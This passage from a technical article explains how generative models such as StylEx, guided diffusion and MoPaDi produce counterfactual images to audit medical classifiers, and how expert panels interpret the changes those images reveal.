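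In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied StylEx to eight medical classifiers and had a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists interpret the results. The final version, published under the same title in *eBioMedicine* (2024), reports the same findings.

### What a style coordinate is

StylEx adapts StyleGAN2, a GAN that builds an image through a series of layers, roughly from overall layout to fine detail. Each layer has a list of numbers that set how strongly its visual patterns appear. Each number is called a style coordinate, and the generators in the medical study had 5,952 of them. A style coordinate resembles a slider in photo-editing software, except that its function emerges during training instead of being assigned by a person.

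Earlier research on StyleGAN2 found that a single coordinate often controls a single visible attribute. In a face generator, for example, changing one coordinate may add glasses and leave most of the face unchanged. Rahman and colleagues had to choose in advance the seven features their generator would control, whereas StylEx can find an attribute that nobody thought to look for.

An ordinary StyleGAN2 invents images from random numbers. To work on real images, StylEx adds an encoder, a network that compresses an image into a list of numbers. The program attaches the classifier's output to this list, converts the combined list into style coordinates with a simple linear formula, and passes them to the generator, which redraws the image. If x is the original image, E the encoder, C the classifier and G the generator, the redrawn image is:

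x′ = G(E(x), C(x))

### The training loss

The encoder and generator train together, against a discriminator, to lower a loss with four terms:

L = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

L_adv rewards realistic images, as L_GAN did in the melanoma audit. L_reg trains the generator so that equal steps in the encoder's numbers change the image by roughly equal amounts.

L_rec keeps the redrawn image close to the original, and has three parts:

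L_rec = ‖x′ − x‖₁ + LPIPS(x′, x) + ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖₁

The first part adds up the differences between pixels. The second, LPIPS, compares features that a standard network extracts from the two images. This comparison matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel differences do. For the third, the program runs the redrawn image through the encoder and compares the resulting list of numbers with the one from the original image. Lang and colleagues left out this third part in the medical study and gave L_rec and L_cls a weight of 0.1 each.

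L_cls measures how far the classifier's output for the redrawn image departs from its output for the original:

L_cls = D_KL( C(x′) ‖ C(x) )

When the generator leaves a tiny spot of blood out of a retinal photograph, L_rec hardly rises because few pixels differ. But if the classifier relies on such spots, its output changes and L_cls rises, which pushes the generator to draw them.

None of the four loss terms rewards the generator for changing the classifier's output. Progressive Exaggeration trains its generator to reach a target output, while StylEx trains its generator to preserve the output and relies on the later search to find changes that alter it. The loss also doesn't require each coordinate to control only one attribute. StyleGAN2 tends to separate attributes this way, but it doesn't always succeed.

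*Explaining in Style* tests the effect of using the classifier in training. For each of six classifiers, its table shows the share of 1,000 images whose classification flipped when the program changed up to ten of the top attributes.

| Classifier | Generator trained with the classifier | Generator trained without it |
|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
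| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |

The classifier made almost no difference for faces, but it was essential for retinas because without it the generator produced only healthy eyes. Signs of retinal disease are small, and a generator can make convincing images without them.

This result is a reason for caution about newer methods that leave the classifier out. *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (2026) presents a StyleGAN-based generator that needs no classifier and edits an image in a quarter of a second, and it reports better images than earlier methods on three medical collections. Such a generator could serve many classifiers without retraining. But like the CycleGAN in the COVID-19 study, it shows how groups of images differ, and some of those differences may not affect a particular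 classifier's output.

### The AttFind search

After training, a search procedure called AttFind looks for coordinates that move the classifier's output towards a chosen class. To learn what makes a classifier call an eye diseased, it starts with a set of images that the classifier calls healthy:

1. For every image and every coordinate, the program raises the coordinate, then lowers it, and records how much each change raises the classifier's score for "diseased".
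2. It averages these changes over the images and discards any coordinate that raises the average score in both directions.
3. It adds the coordinate and direction with the largest average rise to its list.
4. It removes every image whose score that coordinate raised by more than a set threshold, since the coordinate is enough to explain those images.
5. It repeats the search on the remaining images until none are left or the list is long enough.

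The scores are logits rather than probabilities, so a change still registers when the classifier is already nearly certain.

Removing the explained images keeps near-duplicate coordinates off the list. In an invented example with 100 images of healthy eyes, coordinate A clouds the lens and strongly raises the scores of 60 images. Coordinate B clouds the lens slightly differently and raises the scores of 55 of the same 60. Coordinate C reddens the eye and raises the scores of 25 others. B would rank second by average effect alone, though it reveals little that A doesn't. Once the program removes the 60 images that A explains, B has almost no effect on the remaining 40, so C ranks second.

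When the classification of an eye image responds to both clouding and redness, AttFind removes the image after the first round, so its shorter list understates the importance of redness. If one coordinate explained every image, AttFind would stop with a single attribute, even if the classifier used several.

The direction check in step 2 can also discard a real shortcut. It rejects any coordinate that raises the score whichever way it moves, because such a coordinate may only be making the image look strange. But if a classifier had learned that radiographs from very sick patients are often too dark or too light, the check would discard exposure.

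AttFind changes one coordinate at a time, so it can miss attributes that matter only in combination. For a single image, StylEx can also combine attributes, adding the most influential remaining one at each step until the classification flips. In one leaf example, three attributes that each had a small effect together changed the classification.

The researchers also tested whether people could recognise the attributes. Participants saw animations of two attributes and had to match a further animation to one of them. They chose correctly 92 to 98 percent of the time for faces, leaves, cats and dogs. In a second test, other participants described attributes in one to four words. For every attribute but one, all the descriptions had a word in common. However, the images showed familiar subjects, and none were medical.

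### Eight medical classifiers and the 0.15 rule

Lang and colleagues trained a classifier, trained a StylEx generator on the same images, ranked the style coordinates by influence, and showed the top-ranked ones to the panel. They used photographs of the front of the eye from a diabetes screening programme in Los Angeles, retinal photographs from UK Biobank (a large British health study), and chest radiographs from India and the United States.

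| Image | Prediction | AUC | Attributes that passed the filter | Attributes discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of eye | Cataract | 0.873 | 4 | 2 |
| Front of eye | High HbA1c (9% or more) | 0.702 | 3 | 2 |
| Front of eye | Low haemoglobin (below 11 g/dL) | 0.791 | 5 | 2 |
| Retina | Sex | 0.939 | 6 | 1 |
| Retina | Smoking | 0.708 | 3 | 1 |
| Retina | High systolic blood pressure (140 or more) | 0.778 | 4 | 1 |
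| Chest | Any abnormality | 0.969 | 8 | 3 |
| Chest | Black race | 0.961 | 9 | 3 |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Doctors can see a cataract in a photograph, but they don't normally estimate blood sugar or haemoglobin from one.

The study's standard for a classifier worth explaining is an AUC of about 0.8, but the classifiers for HbA1c and smoking reached only about 0.70. The attributes found for those two may really influence the classifiers yet reveal little about the patients.

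Most of the classifiers also predicted the patient's sex, whether the patient was over 60, or both. This let the team check whether an attribute that changed the main prediction also changed the predicted sex or age, which would suggest confounding.

For the ranking, the team first discarded 2,048 coordinates from the generator's earliest layers, which tended to cause coarse and unrealistic changes. They moved each of the other 3,904 up and down by four standard deviations in 1,000 images, 500 from each class. That comes to about 7.8 million redrawn images per classifier. For coordinate a and class k, they then calculated the share of images whose output moved by more than 0.15:

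P(a, k) = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[ |f(xᵢ with a moved) − f(xᵢ)| > 0.15 ]

Here n is the number of images in the class, f is the classifier's predicted probability, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. To pass, a coordinate needed a P above a cutoff in both classes, or above twice the cutoff in at least one. With a cutoff of 10 percent, shares of 12 and 11 percent would be enough, as would 21 and 0, but 18 and 5 would not. The coordinate also had to move the output in a consistent direction. Unlike AttFind, this procedure doesn't remove images that have already been explained, so near-duplicate coordinates can pass.

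A threshold of 0.15 is easy to understand but is stricter for some images than others. Moving an output from 0.50 to 0.65 takes a change of 0.62 on the logit scale, while moving one from 0.01 to 0.16 takes 2.94. The threshold also misses small but widespread effects, so an attribute that shifted every output by 0.14 would score zero.

Four standard deviations is a large step. If a coordinate's values follow a bell curve, the middle 95 percent of images span about that distance, so the step can move an image from one end of the usual range to the other or well past it. The ranking therefore shows how the classifier responds to drastic changes in an attribute, and smaller, everyday differences may matter less.

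The team adjusted the cutoff by hand for each classifier to get about ten attributes, so the number that passed does not show how many attributes a classifier uses. The panel had time to discuss 15 of the 42 that passed. One expert for each type of image chose them for being clear, distinct and realistic, which included looking physiologically plausible. Selecting for plausibility is risky in an audit, because a shortcut may look implausible to a physician if it has nothing to do with the body.

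### The panel and its four categories

*Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (Bennett, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes the panel's nine members: a radiologist, an ophthalmologist, a user experience researcher who had studied how clinics use imaging devices, two social scientists trained in epidemiology, and four AI researchers from the StylEx team. The panel included social scientists because a pattern in medical images can come from who gets care, and where, as well as from biology.

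The clinicians began by describing each attribute in plain words and suggesting a medical explanation. The social scientists and the user experience researcher then read those notes, looked for evidence for and against them, and asked how the data had come about. Next, the whole panel discussed why the attribute might be useful to the classifier. Finally, they agreed on a category:

| Category | Example | Panel's reasoning |
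|---|---|---|
| Known association | Less visible blood vessels on the white of the eye raise the prediction of low haemoglobin | This is a recognised sign of anaemia |
| Known, but could warrant further statistical examination | Wider retinal veins raise the prediction of smoking | Heart disease and diabetes often accompany smoking and may affect the veins |
| New, warrants further investigation | More conspicuous bones raise the prediction of Black race | Bone density may reflect nutrition or environment, which the data do not record |
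| Strong likelihood of confounding or other bias | Larger upper lungs lower the prediction of Black race | Black patients get less screening for chronic lung disease |

The boundaries between the categories are not firm. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary for Google Research with the same title as the study, present the retinal vein finding as a known sign that confirms the method works, while Bennett and colleagues put it in the second, more doubtful category.

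The lung example shows why a wider panel is useful and why its conclusions need testing. A clinician pointed out that enlarged lungs are a sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which is reportedly less common among Black patients. Other panel members replied that doctors screen Black patients for COPD less often, so the reported rates may be too low. That is a good reason to doubt the rates, but it doesn't fully explain the classifier's behavior, because the classifier received radiographs, not diagnoses. Unequal screening could still affect which patients had a radiograph, but testing that would require data on how patients came to the hospital.

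The panel had less protection against hindsight than the readers in the melanoma audit, because its members generally saw five animated examples of an attribute alongside the changes in the classifier's predictions. An expert who already knows that a feature raises the prediction of diabetes can usually think of a reason why it should. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that panel reviews reflect their members' biases and that every hypothesis needs further quantitative testing. They also say that, because racism persists in healthcare, recruiting Black panellists with experience of it would have been prudent.

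### Known signs, possible discoveries and likely confounders

Several attributes were textbook signs. The cataract classifier responded to spokes of cloudiness extending from the edge of the lens towards its centre, and to a dimmer red reflection from the retina. Enlargement of the left side of the heart raised the predicted chance of an abnormal chest radiograph. Narrower retinal arteries raised the prediction of high blood pressure. StylEx found these signs without being given them, which is good evidence that it can recover real ones. These examples don't show how often it does so, because the experts had selected the attributes partly for plausibility.

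The most interesting possible discovery was that a paler eyelid margin made the classifier more likely to predict high HbA1c. The margin contains the meibomian glands, which produce the oil in tears, and earlier studies had found more disease of these glands in people with diabetes. The panel thought the classifier might be detecting a subtle form of this disease, but they also listed irritants, medications, hygiene and makeup as possible causes of the paleness. The whole classifier had an AUC of 0.702, so the pale margin could be at most a weak sign of high blood sugar, and Lang and colleagues warn against using it alone for screening.

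Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the prediction of low haemoglobin. Women of reproductive age often have low haemoglobin and are more likely than men to wear eyeliner. This eyeliner also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was female. The panel suggested repeating the analysis on one sex at a time, and on people with a wider variety of skin tones and eyeliner colours.

Lang and colleagues argue that technical or clinical experts alone would probably have missed the associations their panel found. But they did not compare the panel with a group of clinicians, and it was a medical expert who proposed that makeup was a proxy for sex. The other members added useful questions about age, skin tone and the colour of the eyeliner.

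The classifier was less likely to predict Black race when the collar bones sat higher relative to the top of the lungs. Collar bones tend to look higher in AP radiographs, which hospitals often take at the bedside. Because Black patients have higher rates of hospitalisation, the panel expected more AP images among them, and therefore the opposite effect. But in this collection, AP images made up 68.9 percent of the radiographs from Black patients and 75.9 percent of those from White patients, which is consistent with the effect StylEx found.

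The same counts suggest that this clue is weak. About 15 percent of the AP images and 20 percent of the PA images came from Black patients, so a classifier that used only the view would have an AUC of about 0.53. The actual classifier reached 0.961. The view may explain why the collar bones had an effect, but it explains very little of how the classifier predicts race.

### When the effect ran the wrong way

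The panel did its best investigative work on corneal arcus, a pale ring around the edge of the cornea that becomes more common with age. The medical experts first saw this attribute without knowing whether it raised or lowered the prediction of high HbA1c. They expected a thicker ring to raise it, because a thicker ring suggests an older patient and blood sugar tends to be harder to control with age, but the thicker ring lowered the prediction.

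The first part of their reasoning held up, because a thicker ring also raised the classifier's prediction that the patient was over 60. The unexpected part was therefore the link between age and blood sugar. Researchers who knew the collection explained that the photographs came from a screening programme that referred patients elsewhere once they had serious diabetic eye disease. Those patients tended to have high HbA1c, so the older people who remained were healthier than older people with diabetes in general. This is survivorship bias, the distortion caused by a collection that includes only people who have not yet dropped out.

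Lang and colleagues then plotted HbA1c and rates of diabetic eye disease against age in the collection, and they report that the plots supported this explanation. Older patients might also have had lower blood sugar for other reasons, such as taking their medication more regularly. Records of the patients who left the programme would help settle the question. Whatever the cause, a classifier that treats signs of age as signs of good blood sugar control could make systematic errors in a clinic that keeps its sickest patients.

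Hiding the direction made this case more convincing than the others, because the experts had already committed to a prediction and could not claim afterward that they had expected the result. A panel could make such predictions for every attribute with very little extra work.

### Compared with whole-image pairs

In *Explaining counterfactual images*, a commentary on the melanoma audit, StylEx team members Lang, Traynis and Liu (2023) credit physicians' expertise with making such audits easier. The melanoma audit and StylEx use that expertise at different points. In the melanoma audit, an attribute entered the results only if a dermatologist noticed it, and DeGrave and colleagues warn that a visually subtle change can substantially affect a prediction. StylEx measures each attribute's effect before anyone looks at the images, so a faint change can rank first, and a striking change in the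 same image can't hide it.

The measured effect comes from changing a coordinate, though, and people name the attribute they think it controls. Machine learning researchers first called one attribute "eye makeup", and the panel later narrowed it to the thickness and density of black eyeliner. If the coordinate also darkened the eyelashes, the lashes could cause part of the effect. A coordinate can therefore change extra attributes, as a counterfactual pair can, although probably fewer of them. Adding eyeliner to real photographs would directly test whether eyeliner affects the classifier.

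Even a simple description can contain an error. Lang and colleagues write in their results that the classifier rated overexposed, darker chest radiographs as more abnormal, but their abstract attributes the effect to underexposure.

*Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) criticises StylEx because people may need specialist knowledge to label its attributes and because it finds only a limited range of them. The first objection matters less in medicine, where an audit needs expert judgement anyway. The second is more serious. For the cat and dog classifier, changing ten attributes flipped the decision on only a quarter of the images, and it took 40 to flip 94 percent. An auditor who examined only the first few attributes would have missed much of what that classifier used.

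StylEx also needs more data. The medical study used collections of 119,092 to 282,604 images, and training one generator took eight days on four of Google's TPUv3 chips. DeGrave's team trained generators on as few as 889 clinical photographs. StyleGAN works best when every image has a similar layout, as radiographs and retinal photographs do. Lang and colleagues say it can perform poorly on clinical photographs of skin because the background, lighting and camera position vary so much. StylEx would therefore have been a poor choice for the half of the melanoma audit that used clinical photographs, though it might have suited the dermoscopic images better.

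For some attributes, the experts could see the change in the animations, but none of them could clearly describe it or explain why it mattered. An auditor can then measure the attribute's effect on the classifier but cannot link it to a medical concept, and so cannot judge whether the classifier has found a new sign of disease or a quirk of the camera.

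## Diffusion models and other ways to make counterfactual images

The generators in the melanoma audit and in StylEx are GANs, which generate an image in a single pass. Most newer methods use diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise step by step. Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, reported better image quality than the best GANs of the time and showed that a classifier's gradient can steer image generation towards a chosen class. Auditors can use the same steering to alter a real photograph. The results can be realistic enough to fool specialists, but it is often hard to tell how much of a change comes from the classifier under audit.

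### Adding noise and removing it under guidance

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to images in many small steps until almost nothing of the image is left. After t steps, the image has become:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is the original image, ε is random noise, and ᾱₜ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. When ᾱₜ is 0.25, for example, the noisy image is 0.5 times the original plus 0.87 times the noise. A neural network learns to estimate the noise in such images. It can then turn pure noise into a new image by removing a little noise at a time.

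To alter a photograph, the program adds noise to it, stops partway, and then removes the noise again. Large structures survive under the noise, but the network has to redraw the fine detail, and this gives the classifier a chance to influence the result. An ordinary classifier is unreliable on noisy images, so at each step the program first estimates the clean image:

x̂₀ = ( xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε_θ(xₜ, t) ) / √ᾱₜ

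where ε_θ(xₜ, t) is the network's estimate of the noise. The program runs the classifier on x̂₀ and draws the next, slightly cleaner image from a bell curve with its centre at:

μₜ = μ_θ + Σ_θ · ‖μ_θ‖₂ · ( λ_c · g_c / ‖g_c‖₂ − λ_d · g_d / ‖g_d‖₂ )

The diffusion model supplies μ_θ and Σ_θ, the centre and spread it would use without guidance. The gradient g_c points in the direction that raises the classifier's log-probability for the target class fastest. The gradient g_d points away from the original image, so subtracting it pulls the result back toward that image. The weights λ_c and λ_d set the strength of the pulls toward the target class and the original image. Double bars with a subscript 2 mean the length of a gradient or image treated as a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares.

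*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) introduced this version of the formula, which divides each gradient by its own length so that the same weights would work for different images and classifiers. As a side effect, a classifier with a very weak gradient steers the image as strongly as one with a large gradient. The amount of visible change is therefore a poor measure of the classifier's sensitivity.

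The starting noise level determines how much the model can redraw. With little noise, the result stays close to the photograph, but the model can't make large changes. Adding a lot of noise lets the model reshape whole structures, but the result may no longer resemble the same patient. Augustin and colleagues started halfway through the noise schedule, where they found changes that were meaningful but limited to parts of the image.

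The guidance weights involve a similar compromise. Raising λ_c relative to λ_d, the pull towards the original image, makes the classifier more likely to change its answer but may alter the image more than necessary. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues measured this on photographs of the retina in *Generating Realistic Counterfactuals for Retinal Fundus and OCT Images using Diffusion Models* (2023). Their classifier detected diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels. The table gives the share of altered images that failed to change the classifier's diagnosis at three settings of λ_d.

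| Intended change | λ_d = 0.3 | λ_d = 0.5 | λ_d = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From healthy to diseased | 0% | 1.4% | 4.1% |
| From diseased to healthy | 6.0% | 14.0% | 27.0% |

At 0.2, the model removed lesions more thoroughly but also redrew the blood vessels. The team chose 0.5 by eye, much as the melanoma team had chosen its reconstruction weight.

Unlike the generative model in the melanoma audit, the diffusion model trains without the classifier, so auditors can reuse it when a developer updates the classifier. Each retinal image took a little over a minute to generate.

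### Why the retinal study used a second classifier

Modifying an image by following an ordinary classifier's gradient often changes the classifier's prediction without changing anything a person can see. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) notes that classifier-guided sampling can be interpreted as an adversarial attack. In the retinal study, guidance from the ordinary classifier alone added hardly noticeable lesions to images of healthy eyes.

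The team therefore trained a second classifier to resist small perturbations. For each training image, a program searches for the tiny change that most disturbs the prediction, and the loss penalises the classifier for that disturbance. This discourages the classifier from relying on faint pixel patterns, so its gradient tends to correspond to visible features such as haemorrhages. But the robust classifier's balanced accuracy was only 74.4 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for the ordinary one.

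To explain the more accurate classifier with the help of the robust one, the team used cone projection, a technique from Augustin and colleagues. At each step, the program calculates the gradients of both classifiers. If the robust classifier's gradient is more than 30 degrees from the other, the program turns it until the angle is 30 degrees. It then uses the robust gradient to guide the image.

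### How specialists rated the retinal images

*Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, the final 2025 version of the study, reports a test in which six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers, two of whom co-wrote the study, tried to pick out the generated image from sets of three. The other two images were real photographs with the same diagnosis. Participants were right 36.3 percent of the time, when guessing would give 33.3 percent. With an older method that altered pixels directly, without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists found the generated image 90.4 percent of the time and the AI researchers 80.6 percent.

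In a second test, five ophthalmologists graded 20 real and 20 generated photographs as healthy or diseased. They agreed with the intended label for 81 percent of the real images and 78 percent of the generated ones. The sample is too small to establish that the two rates are equal, since the study's confidence interval for the generated images runs from roughly 64 to 88 percent. The team had picked generated images that more than five participants in the first test had taken for real, so the result applies to the most convincing ones.

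The method did less well on optical coherence tomography (OCT), which produces cross-sections of the retina. Ophthalmologists beat chance in every category and identified 66.7 percent of the images altered to look normal. In severe cases, the model replaced the fluid-filled cavities with ordinary-looking tissue but left the retina too thick.

That thickness could be an important clue about the classifier. The team suggests that the classifier may have learned a shortcut, judging mainly by texture, so that filling the cavities is enough to change its answer. But keeping the generated image close to the original also discourages changes of shape, and the diffusion model may be bad at making them. An auditor could test the first explanation by changing the thickness of the retina in real scans and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

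### The classifier's idea of disease or the generator's

Ophthalmologists' approval shows that an altered image resembles disease. It does not establish that the classifier under audit responds to the features they recognise, and cone projection makes this problem easy to see in the mathematics. When the program turns the robust gradient to 30 degrees, the resulting direction is:

u = cos 30° · v + sin 30° · w ≈ 0.87 v + 0.5 w

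Here v is the direction of the ordinary classifier's gradient, and w is the part of the robust gradient at right angles to it. Moving along v raises the ordinary classifier's output, while moving along w leaves it unchanged, to a first approximation. Augustin and colleagues consider the technique legitimate because the combined step still raises the output. But the visible lesions could come mostly from w, while faint changes along v alter the classifier's answer.

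The retinal team's experiments give some reason to suspect this. Images made from healthy eyes showed signs of disease only when the cone was wider than 15 degrees, and wider cones give the robust classifier more influence. The ordinary classifier could guide the removal of disease on its own, but even there, adding noise may erase small lesions that the diffusion model then replaces with normal retina. Generating the same images without classifier guidance would show how often that happens.

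*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) reports a more direct test on everyday images. It applied the method to a random classifier, whose gradients contain no information about what the classes look like. The robust classifier still supplied meaningful directions through the cone projection, so anyone inspecting the results could have wrongly concluded that the random classifier had learned the classes.

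Two later methods do not need the robust classifier. Farid, Schrodi and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, use a diffusion model that can generate images of a requested class. They compare the model's noise estimates with and without the class request to find the direction in which it would change each patch of the image. They keep the audited classifier's gradient where it points in a sufficiently similar direction and set it to zero elsewhere. This removes much of the meaningless noise, but it could also remove a shortcut. If a skin classifier responds to ruler markings and the diffusion model does not associate them with melanoma, the filter may discard the part of the gradient that would reveal the shortcut to an auditor.

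Luu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, instead use a visual explanation of the classifier to choose the region to alter, and discard part of the gradient. Their images therefore depend on whether that explanation found the right region.

The absence of a change from the generated images is also ambiguous. When the retinal team used a classifier with five grades of disease, the diffusion model rarely produced the large haemorrhages and laser scars typical of the two most severe grades, and the classifier gave those grades probabilities below 0.25 when they were the target. The training data contained few such eyes. An auditor who saw no laser scars in the altered images could not conclude that the classifier ignored them.

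### MoPaDi and cancer tissue

MoPaDi reduces the problem by editing the same numbers that the classifier uses. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues built it for microscope slides of tumours (*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, 2026). A slide is far too large for a network to process at once, so they cut each one into small square tiles.

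MoPaDi is a diffusion autoencoder. An encoder compresses a tile into a list of 512 numbers, z, and a diffusion model uses that list to redraw the tile. Another component, x_T, is a noise image calculated from the same tile that preserves details missing from z. The classifier takes z as its input. To alter a tile, the program changes z and leaves x_T alone:

ẑ = z + 512 · a · d

x̂ = D(x_T, ẑ)

Here d is the direction in which the classifier's score for the target class rises, a sets the size of the change, and D is the diffusion model that generates the image. Raising a in steps produces a series of tiles that approach the target class.

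The approach uses no other classifier, so every change in z comes from the one under audit. But D still determines what the change looks like, and it may add features that usually accompany the relevant one. The approach also works better for classifiers trained on MoPaDi's own features than for a finished product with a different design.

For most tasks, only the patient's diagnosis was available, with no label for each tile. The classifier therefore combined evidence from all of a patient's tiles, and the researchers altered the five that contributed most. They studied four such tasks:

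| Task | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on outside patients | Changes that pathologists saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsatellite instability in bowel cancer | 0.73 | 0.67 | Towards high instability: fewer glands, more solid growth, more mucus |
| Two types of liver cancer | 0.96 | 0.85 | Towards bile duct cancer: more gland-like structures |
| Two types of lung cancer | 0.91 | 0.77 | Towards squamous cancer: fewer glands, more keratin |
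| Two types of breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.70 | Towards lobular cancer: single cells in place of glands |

Microsatellite instability is a genetic sign of faulty DNA repair. The fifth task was to separate bowel tumours from normal bowel lining. Tiles altered to look normal lost their irregular nuclei and gained mucus-producing goblet cells.

These are mostly textbook signs, but the reading protocol made such signs likely. For the bowel and lung tasks, pathologists ticked features on a prepared checklist and knew which end of each series was the original. The main charts count a feature as present if at least one pathologist ticked it. The melanoma audit's free-text descriptions and hidden labels gave readers more chance to report something unexpected.

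Some lung tiles that the classifier now labelled as adenocarcinoma unexpectedly kept features of squamous cancer that are unusual in adenocarcinoma. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier relied more on other features. Another possible explanation is that the generative model failed to redraw those details.

### How the tissue findings were checked

Many of the altered bowel tiles had changed colour, which worried the researchers because hospitals stain their slides differently. A classifier could learn a hospital's stain as a shortcut. To separate stain from tissue structure, they made two hybrids of each original x and altered tile x_cf. One, x_style, had the original structure with the new colours. The other, x_morph, had the new structure with the original colours. The share of the change due to stain is then:

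φ_style = ½ · [ s(x_style) − s(x) + s(x_cf) − s(x_morph) ]

where s is the classifier's score for high instability. The formula averages the effect of the new colours on the old structure and on the new structure. Across 108 patients, the median score rose by 8.9 when the researchers altered tiles towards high instability. Structure contributed a median of 7.4 and stain 1.1. Structure clearly mattered more, but the colour-transfer program does not separate the two perfectly, so the figures are approximate.

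The researchers also ran three independent classifiers on the altered tiles, and the predictions of all three shifted in the intended direction. This is good evidence that the tiles resemble tumours with high instability, but weaker evidence about the audited classifier, because the other three had trained on the same patients and could have learned the same shortcuts. An auditor would be more interested in a feature that changed only the audited classifier's predictions.

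In a further comparison using cell counts, tiles altered towards high instability gained immune cells, as expected from known biology. In breast cancer, however, lobular tiles altered to look ductal still had more connective tissue and fewer epithelial cells than real ductal tumours. Even so, about 97 percent of the altered breast tiles changed the classifier's answer, so a partial transformation was evidently enough.

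Three pathologists and a trainee judged 150 real and 150 generated tiles without knowing which were which. They mistook 41.7 percent of the generated tiles for real ones.

### Leaving out the generator

Kelly and colleagues' September 2026 method avoids the generator's influence entirely by shifting a patch of a healthy-looking image towards pixel values taken from a diseased one. If a small patch does not change the classifier's prediction, the program tries a larger one.

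They tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that existing classifiers had labeled healthy. An altered image counted as a success only if it changed the classifier's answer and stayed within a set distance of the original. When they measured distance with LPIPS, which compares network features and is also used in StylEx, the better version of the method succeeded on 85 percent of brain scans within a distance of 0.25 and on 67 percent of skin images within 0.48. A GAN and MoPaDi succeeded less often at these distances. The GAN's images were suspiciously alike, and MoPaDi sometimes produced a completely different lesion.

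However, the distance limit favours the patch method, because a patch leaves every pixel outside it unchanged, while a generator redraws the whole image and introduces small errors throughout. With looser limits, both generators succeeded more often than the patch method on skin images. MoPaDi may also have been at a disadvantage with classifiers that were not built on its features.

The method can work well for finding how small a change at a chosen place is enough to alter this classifier's diagnosis. It is less useful for identifying which visible attribute the classifier relies on. The program sorts the borrowed pixel values and discards their arrangement, so it can copy the darkness of a pigment network but not its mesh pattern. It also needs suitably varied diseased images to borrow from. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the results useful.

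### Leaving out the classifier

The August 2026 paper *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* instead alters images without using a classifier. Its method compares two collections, such as brain scans with and without tumours. The paper argues that guidance from a classifier can introduce the classifier's own biases, including its shortcuts, into the image.

An encoder turns each scan into a code, and further networks split the code into a part common to both collections and a part specific to one. During training, one adversarial network learns to identify which collection a scan came from using the common part, and another learns to predict the specific part from the common part. The other networks learn to make both predictions fail. The program can then give a healthy scan the specific part of a scan with a tumour and draw the result.

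Keeping out a classifier's shortcuts makes sense if the aim is to show what tumours look like, but an audit is meant to find those shortcuts. Leaving out the classifier also does not remove shortcuts from the data. If one hospital supplied most of the tumour scans, signs of its scanner could end up in the specific part along with the tumours, and nothing in the training loss separates them.

The method shows how two collections of scans differ. Running a classifier on the altered scans then shows whether it responds to those differences taken together. In the paper's test, adding tumours changed the classification in 95.3 percent of scans, and removing them changed it in 91.4 percent. Diffusion methods designed for counterfactual images took between 16 seconds and nearly five minutes per image, so this much faster method could serve as a first screen before researchers use a slower one to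 investigate why a classifier responded.

### Three measures and an image that passes them all

Augustin and colleagues list three requirements for a counterfactual image, and most papers measure some version of each:

- **Validity:** the flip ratio, which is the share of altered images that get the intended answer from the classifier.
- **Closeness to the original:** the average pixel difference or LPIPS.
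- **Realism:** the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a relative of the kernel inception distance that the melanoma team used. Lower is better.

The measures often rank methods differently. When *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* compared methods for adding brain tumours, the diffusion method ACE had a flip ratio of 97.7 percent, an average pixel difference of 0.003 and an FID of 38.6. The paper's own method had a flip ratio of 95.3 percent, a pixel difference of 0.021 and a better FID of 27.5. The better choice depends on the purpose. Farid and colleagues warn that pixel differences can reflect unimportant detail, and FID tends to be good for any method that barely changes the original.

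A high score on all three can still mislead an auditor. Suppose a retinal classifier learned from a collection in which the sickest patients all attended one hospital, where the camera gave photographs a slight yellow tint. The classifier relies on the tint and ignores haemorrhages. A guided diffusion model then adds three small haemorrhages and a trace of yellow to a photograph of a healthy retina. It adds the haemorrhages because the yellow images in its own training data usually contained them.

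| Version of the photograph | Classifier's probability of disease |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 |
| Haemorrhages and yellow tint | 0.95 |
| Haemorrhages only | 0.11 |
| Yellow tint only | 0.94 |

The altered photograph changes the classifier's diagnosis, differs very little from the original, and looks real to an ophthalmologist. The ophthalmologist notices the haemorrhages, overlooks the tint, and reports that the classifier detects a genuine sign of disease. But the classifier relies on the tint, so at a hospital with a different camera it would miss patients with obvious haemorrhages.

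Only the last two rows of the table show the mistake, and none of the three measures requires those rows. Generating thousands more images would not help, because the haemorrhages and the tint would still appear together.

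## What physicians contribute and what they can miss

A physician who compares two versions of an image has four tasks: noticing a change, naming it, judging whether it matters medically, and guessing why the training data linked it to the diagnosis. Each can go wrong separately. In the invented retinal example, the ophthalmologist named the haemorrhages correctly and knew what they meant, but didn't notice the yellow tint.

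### Noticing, naming, judging and tracing

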